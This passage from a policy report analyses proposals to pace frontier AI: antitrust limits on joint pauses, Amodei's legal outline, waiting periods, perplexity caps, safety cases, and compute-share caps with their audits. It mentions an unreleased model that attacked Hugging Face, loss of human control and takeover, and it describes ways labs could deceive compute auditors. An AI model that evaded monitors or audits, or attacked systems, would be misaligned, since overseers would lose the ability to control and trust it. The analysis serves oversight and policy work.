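The labs could let in evaluators without consulting one another. Amodei's second step requires competitors to agree, and American antitrust law makes that risky.

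Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months, a court could view that as an agreement to limit output.

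Arguing that the delay made people safer might not help. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered the case of a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap work would be dangerous, and the Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead sees some chance that judges would be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from a lab. A company's lawyers would still have to warn it of possible years of litigation.

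After a joint delay, customers or other plaintiffs who won in court could collect three times their losses from the labs. State attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

The features that would make a slowdown trustworthy also make it easier to attack in court. Labs would need to commit themselves, warn one another of dangerous results, check compliance and punish cheating, all of which is evidence of an agreement. Felstead applies this to the schemes that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. Purely voluntary pausing carries little legal risk, because each lab decides for itself, and a contract between the labs carries the most. A shared auditor falls in between, because each lab would sign a separate contract with the auditor, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work.

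Holland & Knight similarly says that a court would view an agreement worded as a promise to slow down together much less favorably than a promise to fund safety research together while each lab sets its own timetable. The labs could probably agree to joint funding now, but that would not necessarily delay AI development.

Several legal changes could reduce the antitrust risk. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when an agreement to pause would be judged under the rule of reason. Guidelines could be issued fairly quickly, but they do not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs. Amodei suggests government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. Holland & Knight points out that existing protections, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production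 Act, only partly cover such agreements, so Congress might have to write a new protection.

Felstead thinks the cleanest remedy would be a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at stated capability thresholds, though he considers it the least likely in the near term. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. A careful American lab would also not have to trust its American rivals. Whatever the remedy, he opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies and wants conditions strict enough to stop them from using safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

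## November 2026: Waiting periods, capability limits and safety cases

A law that bound every lab would avoid most of the antitrust risk of a joint slowdown, and in November 2026 leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic began to describe what such a law would require. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs agree on a limit on how well their models can predict text. On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a federal law. Within hours, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

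### Amodei's outline for a law

The law would cover companies whose models are at or near the frontier. Amodei built it on five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in short:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks of a new frontier model when it starts training the model and when it starts using it internally, as well as before release. It also discloses serious incidents that the model causes.
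2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or a private organisation that the government licenses, tests each model. The government can block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab gives independent assessors roughly the access of an employee.
4. **A speed limit.** After finishing a much more capable model, a lab waits 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
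5. **Pacing.** The government can stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set level of capability without safety and security to match.

In June, Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block only a model's deployment. His new outline also covers training and internal use, which addresses much of ControlAI's complaint that such plans leave development unrestricted. It could have applied to the unreleased research model that attacked Hugging Face, if someone had recognised the danger beforehand.

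He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wants a lab that obeys the federal law to remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points.

Anthropic had been lobbying for something weaker, a draft bill that Politico revealed in October. Under the bill, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, only the Commerce Department could have sought to stop a model, and it would have had to persuade a federal judge that the model might cause $1 billion in damage or kill or injure more than 50 people. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on Anthropic's announcements, the risk also had to be imminent, and the bill would have overridden some state rules. An Anthropic policy lead soon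 said the company would revise the part about state law.

The two versions put the burden of proof on different parties. The pacing principle would stop a lab whose safeguards fell short of the standard, while the draft bill would let the lab continue unless the government won in court. Anthropic said in October that the bill contained the policies it had been advocating since June, so it is unclear which version it would fight for if Congress took up the matter. Tech Trenches points out that the speed limit has no bill text or sponsor yet.

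### How a waiting period slows a lab

Labs have used AI to improve AI for years, in small ways such as writing code that filters training data. The extreme case is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without any person intervening or understanding the result. Amodei thinks this may soon become possible and that no company should do it. Banning every use of AI to improve AI would stop a lot of harmless work, while banning only the extreme case would leave people arguing about when a lab had reached it. A waiting period avoids that argument by giving people a fixed time to study each new model before a lab uses it to develop the next one.

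Suppose each new model takes as much research as a lab's staff could do in 12 months without AI. Their current model doubles their speed, and each later model doubles it again. The table shows how long each new model takes to develop, with and without a three-month wait.

| | No wait | Three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Model 1** | 6 months | 6 months |
| **Model 2** | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| **Model 3** | 1.5 months | 3 months |
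| **Model 4** | 0.75 months | 1.5 months |
| **All four** | 11.25 months | 15 months |

Model 2 takes longer because the lab can't use Model 1 for the first three months. The lab does half of the research in that time with its old model, then finishes the rest in six weeks with Model 1's help. For Models 3 and 4, the lab has to work throughout with a model one generation older than its best, so each takes twice as long.

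More generally, if a new model makes research *g* times as fast as the previous one did, a wait of *w* days delays the lab's research by *w*(1 − 1/*g*) days, as long as the wait ends before the next model is ready. A 90-day wait delays research by about 8 days if the new model makes it 10% faster, 45 days if it doubles the speed and 81 days if it multiplies the speed by ten. The rule therefore delays a lab very little while people do most of the research, and much more once AI does.

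Some evidence suggests that the speed-up has begun. According to Tech Trenches, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought around 80% of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, mostly AI that assists researchers rather than working alone. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and progress on well-specified tasks may overstate progress on messier ones.

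The wait does not stop the acceleration. In the example, the time per model still falls from six months to six weeks, because the older models that the lab is allowed to use also improve. An agency with the power to extend the wait could do so in response, if it noticed the acceleration in time.

A lab could also try to get round the rule. It applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab might make ten small improvements, each too small to count. If the waiting period starts only when training ends, the lab might use a model before its training is finished. Legislators could close both gaps, but they would have to define carefully what counts as a new model.

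### Anthropic's 14 days and six weeks

Anthropic is trying a shorter waiting period for its own models. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research once it has decided that internal use is safe. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

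The exemption makes sense, since the purpose of waiting is to let people study the model and prepare for it. But exempt work is hard to separate from other work. If a new model finds a faster way to run safety tests, for example, the same method may well speed up the training of its successor. Anthropic decides which projects are exempt, and Tech Trenches complains that nobody has promised to record which jobs used the new model or to publish the record. Embedded evaluators could check this if Anthropic asked them to. For now, the wait is a rule that Anthropic can revoke, and Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

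Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict a vast amount of text. Amodei says that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. If the company is not satisfied in January, it will wait longer.

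The Straits Times reported that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company also began requiring its most sensitive models to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. According to Mynavi News, it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and is moving over 100 more. These transfers may slow Anthropic for longer than postponing the run does, because the staff will presumably not return to capabilities work in January.

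Outsiders cannot confirm the original date, but they have some reason to believe the delay was real. Anthropic disclosed it in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. But according to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic also wrote in the prospectus that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

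Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay has cost Anthropic little in sales so far. The company released two new models on 9 November but was holding back some others until its filters against misuse improved.

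### How much time these measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, the research group where Lifland works, has estimated how long each measure would delay more dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the estimated delays to two milestones. One is AI that matches the best people at AI research, which would fully automate the field. The other is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

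| Measure | Assumption | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait of 60 to 90 days** | Starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| **Wait of 14 days** | Kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| **Six-week delay to pretraining** | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to the arrival of dangerous capabilities |

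Lifland warns that the figures for the longer wait are very uncertain and come from the middle of wide distributions. He also calls the assumptions behind them generous. Congress could hardly pass such a law by January, and Amodei's rule would cover only large improvements. Any estimate also depends on how much AI will speed up research once it does most of the work, which nobody has observed. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

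The six-week delay slows progress so little mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas in small experiments and use what they learn in the big run, so the model they begin training in January should be better than the one they would have begun in November. The lab does lose six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would make research 5% faster than the current one does, 42 days without it would set research back about two days, or about three if the figure were 8%. This estimate is much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model, but it shows how a six-week delay in training can slow progress by only a few days.

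The delay also happens only once, before AI does most of the research, whereas a 14-day wait applies to every new model, including later ones that would speed up research far more.

Amodei accepts part of this, saying in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research will offset some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He and Lifland may also be talking about different delays. Anthropic's customers could get the next model six weeks late, which matters to a company in a close race, while the most dangerous systems arrive almost on schedule. Lifland thinks his group's figure is slightly too low, but even if the true figure were a week, most of the benefit would have to come from the security and alignment work Anthropic did in the meantime.

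Lifland likes waiting periods but wants longer ones. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, so a few months would be far too short. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, but he does not say how long that would take.

### A shared limit on perplexity

OpenAI's proposals start from perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. In the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that labs should use it to compare their models.

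A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens (HeadTopics, *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*, 2026).

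OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, so perfect prediction would score 0. The table shows OpenAI's figures converted back from logarithms, which are assumed to be natural, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| **GPT-4** | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| **A later model** | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
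| **Future models** | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" in the last range but does not know what they will be. He wants labs to agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One condition might be developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Labs would then agree on the next limit and the conditions for crossing it.

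He is most worried about AI that improves pretraining itself. When OpenAI upgraded to the model that scored 0.76, solutions to open mathematical problems began arriving one after another, and Pachocki thinks a similar run of discoveries about pretraining could come as soon as 2027. Perplexity would reflect the resulting improvement whether people or AI had made the discoveries. A limit on compute might miss it, because labs could train a much better model on the same chips. Mowshowitz reports that a member of METR's staff, writing in a personal capacity, thought perplexity was a better basis for pacing than compute alone for this reason.

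But perplexity measures only pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit set a little below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have blocked GPT-4.5, which was larger, and allowed GPT-5.2 and the reasoning models that came before it. A lab that reached a limit could also stop pretraining and put its chips into reinforcement learning. This is a good reason to use perplexity only alongside tests of what a model can do, as OpenAI suggests.

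Comparing labs is also difficult, because OpenAI's figures come from internal code that outsiders cannot see, and because labs divide text into tokens in different ways. Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible. OpenAI let it use the same test data, and Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, which divides text as OpenAI's models do, scored 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that labs with different tokens might need to measure bits per byte, a version of the score that does not depend on how a model divides text.

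A limit would also give labs near it a reason to want a higher score on the test, whereas labs now want a low one. A lab could raise its score by leaving some of the relevant material out of pretraining and teaching it to the model later. An independent tester with secret test data and access to the whole training process could catch some of this.

Another problem is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Text is never fully predictable, because a sentence can continue in several sensible ways. If the minimum is 0.60, a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same fall removes an eighth. Pachocki expects small drops in the score near the minimum to bring large gains in intelligence, so labs could not space their limits evenly.

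### A limit relative to people

Altman and Brockman apply Pachocki's idea more broadly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The two argue that people might lose control of an AI system far beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned. They also want labs to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, labs would have to show that people can still monitor the models.

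The limit relative to people is more unusual. A lab might satisfy every safety reviewer and still have to stop because society did not want AI that much smarter than people. Labs can't use perplexity to find that point, because it compares models with one another, not with people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

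OpenAI's proposal lacks most of those details. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI did not set the first limit, name anyone to verify compliance or explain what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. OpenAI wants labs to agree on the standards among themselves, whereas Amodei wants them written into law. An agreement between competitors to limit how good their products become could easily run into the antitrust problem.

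OpenAI has so far endorsed a capability limit only in words, though it gave up some secrecy by publishing its scores, which show competitors how its pretraining is going. Microsoft published a score in response, and Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability. Anthropic had not published its own figures by early December. Mowshowitz urged it to, but thought the rules for newly listed companies might prevent this until at least 14 December.

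### Continuing only with an accepted safety case

Amodei's pacing principle and OpenAI's thresholds both let a lab continue once it has shown that its safeguards are good enough. In practice, the lab would probably have to write a safety case for its model, and an outsider would have to accept it.

Amodei bases this on his view that the danger depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a lab should slow down while its safeguards are inadequate, but a halt that continued after the problem was fixed would needlessly delay cures and other benefits. OpenAI argues that shared standards would stop careful labs from losing ground to careless ones, and that labs could meet them by different technical methods. When it paused its most capable models in September,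 it did not know whether its rivals were working to comparable standards.

The rule also has a clear ending, which the 2023 pause letter lacked, and gives labs a reason to spend money on safety research.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, argues against relying on a system in which outside auditors review the case for deploying a model and the lab halts development if the auditors are not convinced.

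He thinks the rule may act too late. A driver heading for a cliff should brake well before the edge, even if he knows exactly where it is, because the brakes may work less well than he expects. A lab can also be dangerous before it deploys anything. If its security is poor, someone could steal its methods and build the dangerous model without the safeguards. Other labs and governments have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a lab that slows down now shows that it is serious. A rule about deployment might also encourage labs to keep models to themselves and test them less, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

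Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let work continue, and would probably approve dangerous models. The lab could then carry on much as before, with official approval. He also mentions the opposite risk, that auditors might hold a lab back for too long.

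Much depends on the auditors, because lenient and strict ones could both say they were applying the same rule. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 models that labs want to use are dangerous. Lenient auditors approve 95% of the safe models and 60% of the dangerous ones, so they pass 76 safe models and 12 dangerous ones. Strict auditors approve 30% of the safe models and 5% of the dangerous ones, so they pass 24 safe models and one dangerous one. The lenient auditors stop eight dangerous models, but people may trust the other 12 more because an auditor approved them. The strict auditors stop 19 dangerous models but also block 56 safe ones.

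The first objection is weaker against a rule that covers more than deployment. Amodei wants assessments when training and internal use begin, and his standards include security. OpenAI worked roughly this way in September, when it stopped a training run because an assumption in the run's safety case had failed. But a lab writing a safety case before training has to predict what the model will be able to do, and Pachocki says labs could not have known in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity. A capability limit would therefore have to leave a wide margin for unexpected abilities.

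The objection that nobody can write a convincing safety case is harder to answer. Supporters of the rule can reply that a lab that can't make one should have to stop. That reply works only if the lab has the burden of proof and the auditors can withstand the pressure. Neither was true when OpenAI released Astra despite outside testers reportedly being unable to say whether it was safe. Under Anthropic's October draft bill, the same uncertainty would have favoured the lab, because the government would have had to prove the danger.

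Lifland, Westover's colleague, expects that letting governments block models would lead to disputed judgements and many huge problems. He still wants governments to have this power because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. That is a good argument for an outside reviewer, but it doesn't show that the reviewer will usually be right.

The two approaches are compatible, and Amodei's outline already combines a safety standard with a waiting period that applies even if a lab persuades auditors that its new model is safe. The disagreement is mostly about which restraint should come first and how strong it should be. Westover thinks the events of 2026 have already shown that full speed is unsafe, and does not want to wait for a mature science of risk assessment. As a stopgap, he suggests barring labs from doing AI research with models less than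 six months old, barring them from doing it with models made after January 2026, or limiting the compute they spend on that research. If a new model would have doubled the speed of research, a six-month wait to use it would delay the lab's research by up to three months.

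## November 2026: Fixed shares of compute and how to verify them

Westover's colleagues at the AI Futures Project have worked out his last stopgap, a limit on the compute that labs spend on AI research, in more detail than his others. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that the US government could make each lab spend at least 70% of its compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a milder version that labs could start without waiting for a law.

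Under this plan, labs regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor verifies the disclosures. The labs then move compute from capability research to serving customers and safety work. OpenAI's 2023 promise covered a fifth of the compute it had at the time, which became a smaller share as the company grew. Larsen and Dean's limit would instead apply to a lab's current total.

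### Where the compute would go

Larsen and Dean illustrate the plan with an imaginary lab.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability research** | 64% | 19% |
| **Serving customers** | 19% | 51% |
| **Customer work that the lab also trains on** | 2% | 1% |
| **Filters against misuse** | 4% | 11% |
| **Safety and other research that adds little capability** | 4% | 11% |
| **Idle** | 7% | 7% |

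They count the customer work that the lab trains on as capability work, which brings the capability totals to 66% and 20%.

Customers would get most of the freed compute, and safety and other research would gain only seven percentage points, so the plan is mainly a way to slow capability research. But safety's share of the lab's research compute would still rise from about 6% to 37%, slightly more than the third of research budgets that Bengio and colleagues wanted in 2023.

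A lab could sell the extra capacity, so a cap would cost it less than a halt, and it could spend the money on more chips. If the lab's total compute tripled, 19% of the new total would equal 57% of the old one, nearly as much as capability research used before the cap. A fixed share therefore delays a growing lab's research but does not hold it at any particular level.

### Counting and sorting the work

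The lab would start by logging every job on its chips. Each entry would list the chip-hours used and, depending on the type of work, details such as who ran the job, which model and data it used, and whether the results went into training.

The lab would then convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. A thousand hours on a chip twice as powerful would count as 2,000 H100 hours. AI classifiers and staff would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and the lab would publish the totals.

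Larsen and Dean count a job as capability work if it makes models at all more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Training on human feedback, which has done both, would use up part of the capability allowance. This definition makes it harder for a lab to pass off ordinary research as safety work, but it could also discourage some useful safety work. Larsen and Dean accept that many cases are borderline. They think the exact line matters less than making sure that no work outside this category can greatly improve the lab's models.

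The August proposal would instead require a lab to publish all the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. An auditor wouldn't need to decide whether a project was really about safety, because rivals could copy any capability advance it produced. The exceptions would be the weak point, since a lab has good reasons to keep some safety research secret, such as tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

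### How a lab could cheat

Lifland points out that besides using hidden machines, a lab could mislead auditors about the compute they can see. Both tricks would also let a lab get around a waiting period.

A lab might describe an experiment on a new training method as a safety test. It could have its own public model do research through an ordinary customer account, or pay for another company's model to do it. It could also claim that busy machines were idle. If the imaginary lab secretly used its whole idle share for capability research, that research would take 26% of its compute instead of the declared 19%.

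An auditor could compare a lab's declared total with outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes such estimates for five developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The comparison might expose a large hidden data centre but would probably miss a small one. The auditor could also check a sample of log entries against the code and transcripts, and ask the staff who ran those jobs about the purpose of each one.

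Physical measurements would be harder to fake than labels. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip in 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their classifier used only the power draw to tell training, inference (running a finished model) and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before.

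That accuracy applies to chips whose users were not trying to hide anything, although Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. A bigger limitation is that much capability research consists of inference. When a lab's AI agents write research code, the chips do the same kind of work as when a customer's agents write code for a shop. Measuring power might reveal a training run on machines that supposedly serve customers, but it can't show what an agent is working on or whether a training run is for safety.

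Experts disagree somewhat about how hard this would be. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says people can verify the amount and allocation of compute now or in the near future. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) rates the feasibility of tracking compute by use as moderate to high, because labs probably already track it closely to control costs. It says the main difficulty is sorting the uses into categories.

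In the longer web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that the basic version of their method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give labs a strong reason to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a lab that reported using 15% for capability research might be using 21%, two-fifths more than it reported. An auditor could still tell such a lab from one using 64%.

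### What the labs have disclosed

Anthropic took part of the first step before Larsen and Dean published their plan. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, lists three measures that would help the public follow AI development: how compute is allocated, how much AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that the 6% estimate for safety work covered a single week, 13 to 20 July. AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research compute that week.

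Anthropic published these figures before any embedded evaluator had started work there, but it plans to have evaluators monitor such measures. Anthropic may also need better records. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan notes that the 6% estimate relied on best-effort labels, and that Anthropic told investors it plans and assesses its compute as a whole "rather than by individual workload". Labs may track their total compute carefully without knowing precisely what each job was for.

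No frontier lab appears to have publicly answered Larsen and Dean's proposal by early December. By this report's grades, the labs have ignored the cap, and Anthropic has adopted a limited, unaudited form of disclosure that it can revoke.

### How much time a 15% cap would buy

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (extremely fast progress driven by AI that improves AI) by about a year. They call the estimate rough and are not very confident in any detail of the plan. They also think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to establish something more durable, such as an international agreement.

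A simple calculation gives a similar delay. If a lab cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 15%, it keeps less than a quarter of its research compute. If its total compute doubles every six months, it returns to its original amount of research compute after slightly more than two doublings, or about 12.6 months. If the total doubles only once a year, this takes about 25 months. The actual delay could be shorter, because the lab's software keeps improving, or longer, because the AI helping with its research would be less capable.

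The cap covers small experiments as well as large training runs, so it would also slow the kind of research Anthropic continued during its six-week delay. Lifland adds that better methods discovered during such a delay could cause a sudden jump when training resumes, and that someone could steal them in the meantime.

### Three estimates of what less compute does

The more that better ideas can make up for fewer chips, the less a compute limit slows progress. Researchers have studied this in at least three ways.

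One estimate, made with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, is for a much harsher cut than Larsen and Dean's. In this scenario, a lab suddenly loses nine-tenths of the compute it uses for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs, and gets no new chips afterwards. The median estimate is that the lab would take about six times as long to get from one level of capability to another as it would if it had kept all its chips but got no new ones, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

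The slowdown is less than tenfold because the lab keeps the models it has already trained and goes on improving its software. Progress falls to a tenth of its former speed at first, then partly recovers as better software makes each remaining chip more useful. Suppose the cut divides research effort by *n*, and *β* measures how quickly further software improvements get harder to find. In the long run, progress is slower by a factor of

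*N* = (*n* × 10^*β*)^(1/(1 + *β*)).

For example, suppose research effort falls to a quarter, so *n* is 4. If *β* is 1, each doubling of software efficiency makes the next doubling twice as hard, and *N* is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. If improvements never got harder, *β* would be 0 and the slowdown would be only fourfold. If they got harder extremely quickly, the slowdown would approach tenfold.

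With the same invented figures, cutting research compute from 64% to 15% of the total would slow progress by a factor of about 3.2. A stage of development that would have taken six months would take about 19, a delay of 13 months. If the stage would have taken only one month, the delay would be just over two months. A cap therefore causes a shorter delay if the intelligence explosion would otherwise be very fast.

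The sixfold estimate is uncertain mainly because nobody knows exactly how fast software is improving now. Another important input, how strongly software research depends on compute for experiments, came from a poll of AI researchers.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies slower growth in compute instead of a sudden loss. It measures progress by the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, this length doubled about every seven months while research compute grew at a steady rate. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length, which would then double about every 14 months.

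They applied this to OpenAI's forecasts, in which spending on compute grows more slowly from about 2028. An AI that could succeed at month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an AI that succeeded 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model by comparing small and large versions of two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Task length rose fairly predictably with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. They do not consider this decisive, because they had only two families and the gains seemed to level off slightly at the top of that range.

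Their most important assumption is that compute for experiments, not the supply of researchers, limits the discovery of better methods. This rules out an explosion in which huge numbers of AI researchers speed up progress without more chips. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, mostly because of the company's own use of AI. That is some reason to doubt the assumption, but it is not conclusive because Anthropic was also getting more compute.

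In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) was more sceptical about limits on compute. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original researchers needed for each. About half would still have been possible if nobody could use more than eight H100 chips, or more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, used one machine with eight older chips.

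Barnett concluded that caps alone were unlikely to dramatically slow the discovery of better methods. But he counted only the experiments that researchers reported when they first published an idea, which excludes failed attempts and many later tests at larger scale. He also left out the leading labs' secret methods and everything after pretraining. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully.

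The number of operations needed to develop an innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the quarter of innovations that needed hardly any. On that trend, a typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thought caps at that level might slow progress.

### Why the answers differ

Barnett's result does not necessarily conflict with a sixfold slowdown, because he asked only whether researchers could have made a given discovery with limited compute. He did not examine how many ideas a lab could test in a month, or how long it would take to train a large model using the ones that worked.

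Suppose a lab tests 100 ideas a month and five work. With 15% of its compute for capability research instead of 64%, it could test about 23 and should expect roughly one to work. It would still have far more than eight chips, so it could make any of the discoveries in the half of Barnett's list that needed the least compute, but it would make them more slowly and have less compute to train a model that used them. Barnett's evidence is more worrying for a worldwide ban, because a small group with a few chips might keep finding better methods.

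The other two studies differ mainly in how they restrict compute. Slowing the growth of compute sets a lab back further each year, while a cap at a fixed share reduces research compute once and then lets it grow as fast as before. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a lab under a 15% cap would fall behind by a fixed time (12.6 months if its compute doubles every six months, as calculated above) and then progress at its old speed. A government that wanted the delay to keep growing would have to lower the share over time or restrict the supply of chips.

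None of these researchers observed a frontier lab working under a cap. Their results support the view that a large cut would slow a lab down, but are not precise enough to distinguish a six-month delay from a two-year one.

### Who should give up compute for safety

Larsen and Dean propose taking compute from capability research. Gan asks whether taking it from customers would be better, and his answer depends on what happens when development is finished.

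In his model, a lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, their shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The lab takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. A regulator wants to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, defined as permanent loss of human control over AI, during that time. It accepts two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late. The second limit represents the risk that a rival overtakes the lab.

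If the compute for extra safety research is taken from customers, they get less service, but development stays on schedule. If it is taken from capability research, better models arrive later. That delay gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world to the dangers of each level for longer. With Gan's figures, the extra preparation outweighs the longer exposure, and a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than one taken from customers.

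It may still be the wrong choice, because the delay also affects customers. Once development is finished, the lab no longer needs compute for capability research and can offer it to customers. If they can use it at once, they lose a lot with every month of delay, and they would lose less by giving up some of their compute now. This holds if customers would use more than 63.5% of the lab's compute after development ends. If they would use less than that, they lose less from delay, and capability research should give up some compute too.

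The timing of safety work matters even more than who pays for it. The table shows the results when customers pay.

| Plan | Share for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Full speed** | 5% | 75% |
| **Constant extra safety** | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| **More safety early, with one change** | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| **More safety early, with up to 11 changes** | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

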